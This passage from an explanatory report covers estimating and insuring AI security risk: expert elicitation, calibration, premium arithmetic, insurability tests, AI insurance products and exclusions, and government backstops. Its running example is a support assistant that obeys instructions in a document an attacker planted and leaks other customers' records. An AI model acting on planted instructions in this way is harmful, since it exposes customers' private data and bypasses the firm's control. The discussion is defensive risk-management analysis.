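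The arithmetic mean suits a firm that thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. There would then be a one-in-three chance that the risk is 20%, and that case is expensive enough to outweigh the other two. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three experts are estimating the same number and are as likely to be four times too high as four times too low.

Both averages can depend too much on one expert. The 20% answer accounts for more than three-quarters of the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is more sensitive to low answers, so a single expert who considers the attack practically impossible can make it tiny. If the first expert had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the geometric mean would have fallen from 4.6% to 1%, but the arithmetic mean only from 8.7% to 8.3%.

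The arithmetic mean is the better default for a purchase like this one, where the firm wants the lowest expected cost. But the firm should first ask why the answers are so far apart. The expert who said 1% may have assumed that the assistant can read only the logged-in customer's orders, and the one who said 20% may have assumed that it can read everyone's. In that case they estimated the risk of two different systems, and the average would not be a sound estimate for either.

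If the disagreement is real, the firm can calculate how much settling it is worth. Buying the control now is worth $13,333 a year on average. If the firm knew which expert was right, it would buy the control only if the 20% estimate was correct, in which case it would gain $70,000. The chance of that is one in three, so the average gain would be $23,333. The firm could spend up to the difference, $10,000, on tests or better data before deciding, provided they would show for certain who was right.

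### How far to trust an expert

An expert is well calibrated if things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and if their 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. Checking this requires outcomes, and attacks on ML systems have produced very few. The available evidence on experts' calibration is indirect and not very reassuring.

Panels of experts can reach different answers to the same question. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), two panels estimated the probability that a criminal using AI would develop working malware. Lorenz and Fritz calculated that the panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A gap that large in the yearly chance of a $500,000 loss would change the expected yearly loss by $83,000.

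Experts also vary in how well they recognise their own uncertainty. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wider range. In the ransomware study, the correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range was 0.38 on average, and it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 for individual experts. The experts were asked how much AI would increase a starting figure, but one overlooked that figure and gave an estimate three times lower.

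In a more encouraging test, Murray and colleagues gave an expert twelve probabilities to review, having secretly falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This shows the expert was paying attention and could recognise a wrong number, but the test involved only one person, and spotting a bad estimate is easier than producing a good one. The researchers acknowledge that experts who are shown a finished estimate may stay too close to it.

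Language models tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In Lorenz and Fritz's tests, the panellists' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated intervals. If errors follow a normal curve, a range that contains the truth 60% of the time must be about twice as wide to contain it 90% of the time. If a firm entered the original range into a simulation as a 90% range, bad years would look much rarer than they are.

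Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation with calibration, which the firm could do with little effort. Before asking about yearly losses, it could ask each expert for 90% ranges for 20 quantities it can soon check, such as how many of 200 test attacks will get past a filter. A well-calibrated expert has a 96% chance of getting at least 16 right, compared with 5% for someone whose ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The firm could then give more weight to the better estimators. They might still be wrong about how often criminals will attack, but the firm would at least rely less on people who are overconfident about things anyone can measure.

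### False precision

Critics worry that such models make guesses look like measurements. The figure of $43,333 a year is the average of three opinions that imply anything from $5,000 to $100,000, but its precision can give the impression that somebody measured the losses. Once the figure is in the firm's risk register, managers may compare it with the estimated cost of a database breach, which is based on much better data.

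Splitting the problem into steps can make this worse. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that if experts agree on narrow questions but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and a model built by the organisers would hide that disagreement. The commenter expected better answers from asking experts directly about total damage, because they could allow for things the model leaves out, such as more attackers adopting a profitable method or victims improving their defences.

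Biosecurity researchers have used this direct approach. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that when asked about the total they may each be imagining a different attack. A model with explicit steps also shows where the risk comes from, which a single number can't. Both sides have a point, and our firm could afford to use both approaches. If its experts' estimates for the steps multiply to 2%, but the same experts put the total at 15%, the firm has probably left out an attack route or someone misunderstood a question. SaferAI would like to compare the approaches this way but has lacked the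 time and money.

The best argument for putting a number on a risk is that other people can then challenge the number. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* cites the first large probabilistic study of nuclear reactor safety, published in the United States in 1975. Critics objected to its estimates, and the nuclear regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the danger than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with such faults. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to AI security, because attackers, unlike reactor parts, look for new weaknesses after engineers fix the old ones.

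Numerical estimates are also easier to update than a rating of "medium". Suppose our firm starts by treating its three experts as equally likely to be right, giving each a weight of 1/3. Each year without a leak makes the 20% estimate less believable, because that expert gave such a year an 80% chance, while the expert with the lowest estimate gave it 99%. The firm multiplies each expert's weight by the chance that expert gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

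| What the firm observes | Average chance of a leak in the next year | Is the $30,000 control worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8.7% | Yes |
| One year without a leak | 7.9% | Yes |
| Five years without a leak | 5.5% | No |
| A leak in the first year | 16.4% | Yes |
| One year without a leak at 20 similar firms | 2.4% | No |

With only its own records, the firm would need five years without a leak to change its decision, and by then it would probably be using a different model and facing different attackers. One year of records from 20 similar firms would be enough if those firms noticed and reported every leak and their losses were independent. Independence is doubtful if they all rely on the same model.

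## How do insurers treat a risk they cannot price from past claims?

A firm that can't estimate the risk from its support assistant may prefer to pay an insurer to take on that risk. The insurer doesn't have the data to estimate it either, but has to set a price and keep it for a year. In 2026 some insurers responded by excluding AI from their policies, while others sold AI policies priced from tests and audits instead of past claims.

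### What a premium pays for

A premium has to cover the average cost of claims, the insurer's running costs and profit, a margin in case its estimate of that average is wrong, and a return for the investors whose capital pays the claims in bad years.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms like ours, each with a 2% chance a year of a $500,000 leak, so the average claim is $10,000 per firm. The insurer holds enough capital to pay every claim in 99 years out of 100, its investors expect 10% a year on that capital, and 30% of each premium goes on running costs and profit. Before any margin for a wrong average,

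premium = (average claim + cost of capital) / (1 − 0.30)

| | Known rate of 2%, separate losses | Rate equally likely to be 0.5%, 1.5% or 4% | Half the risk comes from a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total claims in a one-in-100 year | $15.5 million | $26 million | $252.5 million |
| Average claim per firm | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of capital per firm | $550 | $1,600 | $24,250 |
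| Running costs and profit per firm | $4,520 | $4,970 | $14,680 |
| Premium | $15,070 | $16,570 | $48,930 |

In the last column, separate attacks hit 1% of the firms in an average year, and about once every 50 years, a failure of the model they share causes leaks at half of them. A firm that expects to lose $10,000 a year might pay $15,070 to insure against a bad year, but it probably wouldn't pay $48,930.

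Uncertainty about the rate adds only $1,500 to the premium in the middle column because the average of the three rates is still 2%. If the insurer priced for 2% and the true rate was 4%, it would pay out $20,000 per firm, more than it had collected. An insurer that doubts its average therefore adds a further margin or declines to quote.

### Six tests of insurability

Insurance scholars have long used tests to decide whether private insurers can cover a risk. Berliner published a well-known list of eight in 1982, which Leung and colleagues condense into six. The last column of the table is based on their assessment of a foundation model's failure against these tests.

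| Test | An attacker steals records from one firm | A shared foundation model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is the loss a matter of chance? | Mostly, though a careless design makes it likelier | Yes |
| Can the insurer estimate its frequency and cost? | Only roughly | Partly |
| Do customers' losses happen separately? | Yes, unless the attacker reuses the method elsewhere | No |
| Does the loss have a ceiling? | Yes, the policy's limit | No |
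| Can customers afford an adequate premium? | Probably | No |
| Is the loss free of deliberate or careless acts by the customer? | Mostly, since an outsider attacks | Yes, since customers don't control the provider |

A single theft is nearly insurable, and the main obstacle is estimating the average loss. A better estimate wouldn't be enough to make the shared model insurable, because the earlier calculation of correlated losses applies however well the insurer knows the average. Leung and colleagues slightly overstate the possible loss by calling it unbounded. If 1,000 policies each have a limit of $500,000, the insurer can owe at most $500 million. But it would need capital for most of that sum, which makes the premium unaffordable.

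### 55 threats and 26 policies

To see how insurers treat AI in practice, Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. These were 14 products that offer cover for AI, six ordinary types of policy, such as cyber insurance, and six sets of exclusions. Three people separately coded all 1,430 combinations, using insurers' web pages, regulatory filings and the trade press. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious code if any doubt remained.

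They found a public position in only 461 combinations. In 243 of these (52.7%), the insurer said it covered the threat (affirmative cover). Another 127 (27.5%) were silent, so the outcome would depend on how a court or claims handler read general wording. In the other 91 (19.7%), the insurer excluded the threat.

These percentages give every product equal weight, however many customers it has. Four products (those of AIUC, Coalition, Armilla and Testudo) account for 137 of the 243 affirmative codes, and two sets of exclusions account for 72 of the 91 exclusions. The 52.7% is therefore a poor guide to how many businesses have cover.

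The study sorts threats into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Insurers say they cover it | Evasion, poisoning, invented answers, copyright claims |
| 2. Mostly silent | Staff using AI tools without approval, attacks that run up a firm's computing bill |
| 3. Insurers exclude it | Threats that a particular insurer has removed from older policies, though another may cover them |
| 4. Outside ordinary private insurance | The "lethal trifecta", exaggerated claims to investors about AI, failure of a shared foundation model |

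Insurance products cover attacks on models surprisingly often. Nine affirm cover for evasion, tied with copyright claims for the most of any threat, and eight affirm cover for poisoning. Prompt injection is harder to classify. Several AI policies, including Armilla's and AIUC's, appear to cover it, but the lethal trifecta that lets an attacker profit from it is in the fourth tier. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one part of the trifecta before looking for insurance. They expect most prompt injection claims to go to cyber insurers in the near term, with AI policies covering losses that cyber policies don't.

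They judge that the first-tier threats do reasonably well on all six tests. For the test of an adequate premium, they point out that several insurers already quote a price. This is weak evidence, because those insurers could be wrong about the risk.

The study measures only what insurers say in public, which is its main limit. A product page that names a threat counts as affirmative cover even if the contract would not pay, so Leung and colleagues treat their count of affirmative cover as an upper bound. None of the AI products has a published record of how its claims developed over time, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years. A companion study matched the 55 threats to 3,054 public incidents and found little connection between how often a threat occurred and how many products covered it. Model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, had seven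 affirmative codes and no recorded incidents, while deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three affirmative codes.

### A claim after the leak

Silent cover can leave a firm in dispute with its insurer when it needs the money. Many cyber policies cover "unauthorised access" to a computer system. In our leak, the attacker planted a document, and the assistant used its own valid account to look up the records. The firm could argue that the attacker gained access through the assistant, and the insurer could reply that every lookup was authorised.

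Even a firm with the right policy has to prove what happened. An ordinary breach investigation looks for an intruder, but an attack that works through the firm's own AI system may involve no intrusion. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the evidence needed in such cases. The firm should be able to show which instructions were active, which documents the assistant retrieved, which model version answered, and which tools and credentials it used.

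The firm also has to show what the assistant could and couldn't do. Under this scheme, software that blocks the assistant from looking up other customers' records earns a high score, while an instruction in the prompt to stay away from them earns a low one because the assistant could still read them. The firm needs to save its evidence at the time, since the provider may have replaced the model before a claims handler asks about it.

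### Exclusions since January 2026

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, drafted them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion, which applies to policies for company managers and professional mistakes. *The coverage gap* (aicentral) points out that exclusions take effect when a customer renews, so they can spread through a market within about a year without any new law.

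The standard wording defines generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses. Our assistant clearly fits this definition, but a fraud detector that returns only a score might not. The same insurer could therefore exclude prompt injection against the assistant and still cover evasion of the fraud detector.

These exclusions matter less for the leak itself, because a firm would normally claim for stolen records on its cyber policy. General liability policies mainly cover injuries and property damage, so the exclusions leave a gap in coverage if an attacker makes the assistant give dangerous advice and a customer gets hurt.

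Trout and colleagues consider exclusions a healthy correction, because insurers had been covering AI risks they never priced. But an insurer that excludes AI also stops collecting claims data about it. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, argues that insurers should instead reward customers who follow established frameworks such as NIST's. That would keep firms covered, although nobody has shown how much following NIST's framework reduces claims.

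### What insurers use instead of claims

Specialists have moved into the gap. The table shows four of them as of May 2026.

| Insurer | What it sells | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure, since 2018) | Backing for a vendor's promise about how well its model performs | Measured performance, regular reports and a limit on each guarantee |
| Armilla (since April 2025) | Liability cover for model errors and agent failures, up to $25 million | Public lists of threats, at least for its separate product warranty |
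| AIUC (since July 2025) | Liability cover for AI agents, including data leaks, up to $50 million | An audit against its own standard, AIUC-1 |
| Coalition (AI added in 2025) | AI cover within a cyber policy, and a separate service for deepfakes | Experience with ordinary cyber insurance |

With a performance guarantee, nobody has to decide whether an attack or an error caused the loss. Suppose a vendor promises a bank that its fraud detector will catch 95% of fraudulent payments. If fraudsters learn to evade the detector and the rate falls to 90%, the vendor compensates the bank and Munich Re reimburses the vendor. The same arrangement would do little for our firm, because the assistant could handle 100,000 conversations correctly, leak 10,000 records in one more, and still have a success rate above 99.99%.

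AIUC-1 is an audit standard for AI agents. Trout and colleagues compare it with three others, including ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Both require testing, but only AIUC-1 sets scores that an agent must reach in standard tests, so an auditor checks how many attacks get through as well as whether the agent has a defence. Testers repeat the tests every quarter, and AIUC updates the standard quarterly too. The standard doesn't cover the model provider or the cloud host, so much of the firm's value chain remains unexamined.

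AIUC writes the standard and also sells the insurance. Trout, the lead author of the comparison, works for AIUC, as the paper discloses. AIUC and Armilla are managing general agents, which design and sell policies while other insurers supply the capital that pays the claims. This weakens the usual defence of combining standards and insurance, which is that an insurer has its own money at stake and will insist on honest tests.

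All these insurers can also limit their possible losses. Trout and colleagues report that most limits are in the tens of millions of dollars, and that insurers often exclude large outages at a model provider. They recommend that insurers also exclude any loss caused by a failure of the underlying model. For prompt injection, such an exclusion could remove most of the cover, because the attack works only if the model follows the hidden instruction. The claims handler would have to decide whether to blame the provider's model or the firm for connecting it to every customer's records. Trout and colleagues concede that this is often impossible without good logs.

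### Pricing from an agent's log

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose using the log of an agent's actions to set the price as well. Their program sorts each action into types such as reading, writing or deleting, and scores it on whether it can be undone, how far the damage could spread, how uncertain its outcome is, how late it comes in the task and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The program combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets to estimate the chance and size of a loss. Then

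expected claim = chance of a loss × traceability × insurer's share × average payment

The payment is the loss minus the deductible (the first part, which the customer bears), up to the policy's limit. For a $500,000 leak, with a $50,000 deductible and a $400,000 limit, the payment is $400,000. If the chance of a leak is 2%, the traceability score is 0.9 and the insurer bears 90% of the payment, the expected claim is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $400,000 = $6,480. The premium is the expected claim plus a percentage margin and a charge based on the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

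In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, this method cut the average pricing error to $569, from $17,700 under a single price for every user of a product. The single price also led to what insurers call adverse selection. Careful customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and left, so the remaining customers were riskier on average and the price had to rise.

The $569 figure is much less impressive than it looks because the losses that the prices had to match came from the researchers' own scoring rules, and the method set its prices from the same information. A better test used 5,000 real logs from coding agents. The score ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is useful but far from precise. Xu and colleagues say that their results can be used to compare pricing policies but shouldn't serve as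 final rates.

Better prices alone also didn't keep the simulated insurer solvent. When premiums included a full charge for the worst outcomes, they covered claims and costs in 79.8% of cases, up from 4.5% without it, but fewer customers bought cover. Prevention reduced the estimated losses themselves. On 1,000 real coding logs, the average of the worst 5% of these losses fell by 72% when someone checked the riskiest tasks before the agent acted. This required checking 18.8% of tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers needed to check 51.3% for the same result.

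The method applies only to agents with a fixed role and limited permissions, so our assistant would qualify. But under its scoring, an action that only reads data cannot cause a claim. That rule makes sense for an agent that might delete a database, but it is wrong for our assistant, which might read someone else's orders and show them to a stranger. An insurer would have to change the rule before using the method for data theft, and would still need to estimate how often attackers attempt it.

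### Cyber insurance and the ransomware shock

Cyber insurers started with little data too. California's breach notification law, the first in the United States, took effect in 2003, and other states followed. Reporting rules for critical industries came in the 2010s. Major insurers did not form a company to pool their data, CyberAcuView, until 2021, because they thought keeping claims data private gave them an advantage.

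Cyber insurance has had modest results after two decades. FDD (2025), a Washington research institute, finds that most damage from cyber attacks is uninsured, that pricing remains immature and that a robust record of claims is still decades away. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses. Even businesses with a policy recover only 28% of the loss from an average breach. Cyber insurers also pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, which insure insurers.

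Ransomware then increased the risk faster than insurers raised their prices. Competition had kept premiums low and made it hard for any one insurer to demand better security. When claims surged in 2020 and 2021, prices jumped. According to the broker Marsh, American cyber insurance cost 130% more in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. At that rate, a firm that had paid $20,000 would have had to pay $46,000, and often also install the second login step that insurers had begun to require.

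Some insurers coped much better than others. Trout and colleagues compare loss ratios, the share of premiums spent on claims, at the 20 largest American cyber insurers. The gap between the best five and the worst five widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. They take this as evidence that choosing customers carefully and helping them improve their security reduces claims. It probably does, but with only five insurers in each group, a few very large claims could explain part of the gap.

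Insurers of AI may have less time to learn from claims. If the length of tasks that agents can take on doubles every few months, as Trout and colleagues report, a claim from two years ago may concern a system that no longer exists. Insurers who followed the traditional approach of offering a little cover and expanding it as claims come in would then always be relying on outdated claims.

### A blueprint for an AI insurance market

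The July 2026 blueprint by Trout and colleagues is meant to avoid that delay. It has eight parts: shared incident data, catastrophe models, technical standards, clear contracts, customer selection, pricing, monitoring, and help after an incident. The goal is to let large companies buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030, whereas the largest limit in the table above is $50 million.

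The pricing part uses a simple formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of one loss, and exposure is how much the customer uses the AI. The other factors adjust for the system's safeguards, the industry and the risk that many customers have losses at once, which insurers call accumulation. Suppose a leak costs $500,000 and happens once in a million conversations, and the customer's AI assistant handles 20,000 conversations a year. The expected annual loss is $10,000. With factors of 0.75 for good safeguards, 1.2 for the industry and 1.5 for accumulation, and a profit margin of 10% of the premium, the annual premium is $15,000.

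Until claims arrive, the probability would come from tests of how often the system fails in realistic use, and attacks by hired testers would show how bad a failure could be. The advantage is that the tests measure the customer's own system as it is now. For attacks, though, the formula leaves out how often attackers try. If one message in 10,000 is an attack and 1% of attacks succeed, the assistant leaks once in a million conversations. If five messages in 10,000 are attacks, the same assistant with the same test results leaks five times as often and should cost $75,000 to insure.

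Insurers would begin monitoring with frequent audits and later use data from model providers, such as which model version a customer runs and which tools its agents call. This data would make cover cheaper for small firms, because insurers wouldn't have to inspect each one. Insurers could also use it to see how many customers depend on the same model.

The plan has an encouraging precedent in American anaesthesia. Insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential malpractice claims to write safer procedures, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for those who adopted them. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment probably contributed. The comparison suits AI errors better than attacks, because attackers, unlike the hazards of anaesthesia, adapt to defeat new safeguards.

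The parts also depend on one another. Insurers need standards to select customers, claims to improve the standards, and customers to produce claims. Trout and colleagues accept that competing insurers won't build all this without pressure from reinsurers, industry bodies and governments.

### Should the government stand behind the market?

In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the research institute CSIS, Allen (2026) argues that insurance could speed up AI adoption instead of slowing it down. One of Allen's four proposals for an American AI insurance market is a public backstop, introduced in stages and modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Under the original Act, private insurers covered the first $60 million of damage from a reactor accident and the government promised up to $500 million more.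 Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool that reactor operators pay into after an accident.

The case for a government backstop is that private insurers can't hold enough capital for the worst events, and may withdraw from the whole market after one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, terrorism cover became so scarce that major construction projects stopped, and the US government stepped in to support the market. If insurers knew the government would pay for losses above a certain level, they could offer more cover below it. Trout and colleagues put the private market's limit at roughly $50 billion for a single catastrophe.

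The first argument against a government backstop is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. Leung and colleagues compare six ways to handle the failure of a shared model and rate a government backstop worst for moral hazard. AI companies could take risks at taxpayers' expense unless the law made the companies and their insurers bear a substantial first share of any losses. The government would also have to define the event that triggers payment, and no AI failure has yet caused insured losses large enough to guide that definition.

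Two other proposals would commit less public money. Dattani (2026), who works for AIUC, suggests in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that frontier AI companies insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, which would enforce standards and review incidents. Each company would have a financial reason to worry about its competitors' security. With so few members, however, one very large loss could exhaust the fund.

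In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the US government have insurers price severe AI scenarios, as it already does for imaginary terrorist attacks. This exercise could begin soon and would show which insurers had too many customers using the same model. It can estimate what a given disaster would cost, but insurers would still have to judge how likely that disaster is.

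A backstop for catastrophes would do little for the policy our firm wants to buy. An attack that cost 1,000 firms $500,000 each would total $500 million, 1% of the $50 billion threshold. Private insurers together have enough capital to cover that loss, provided it doesn't all fall on one company.
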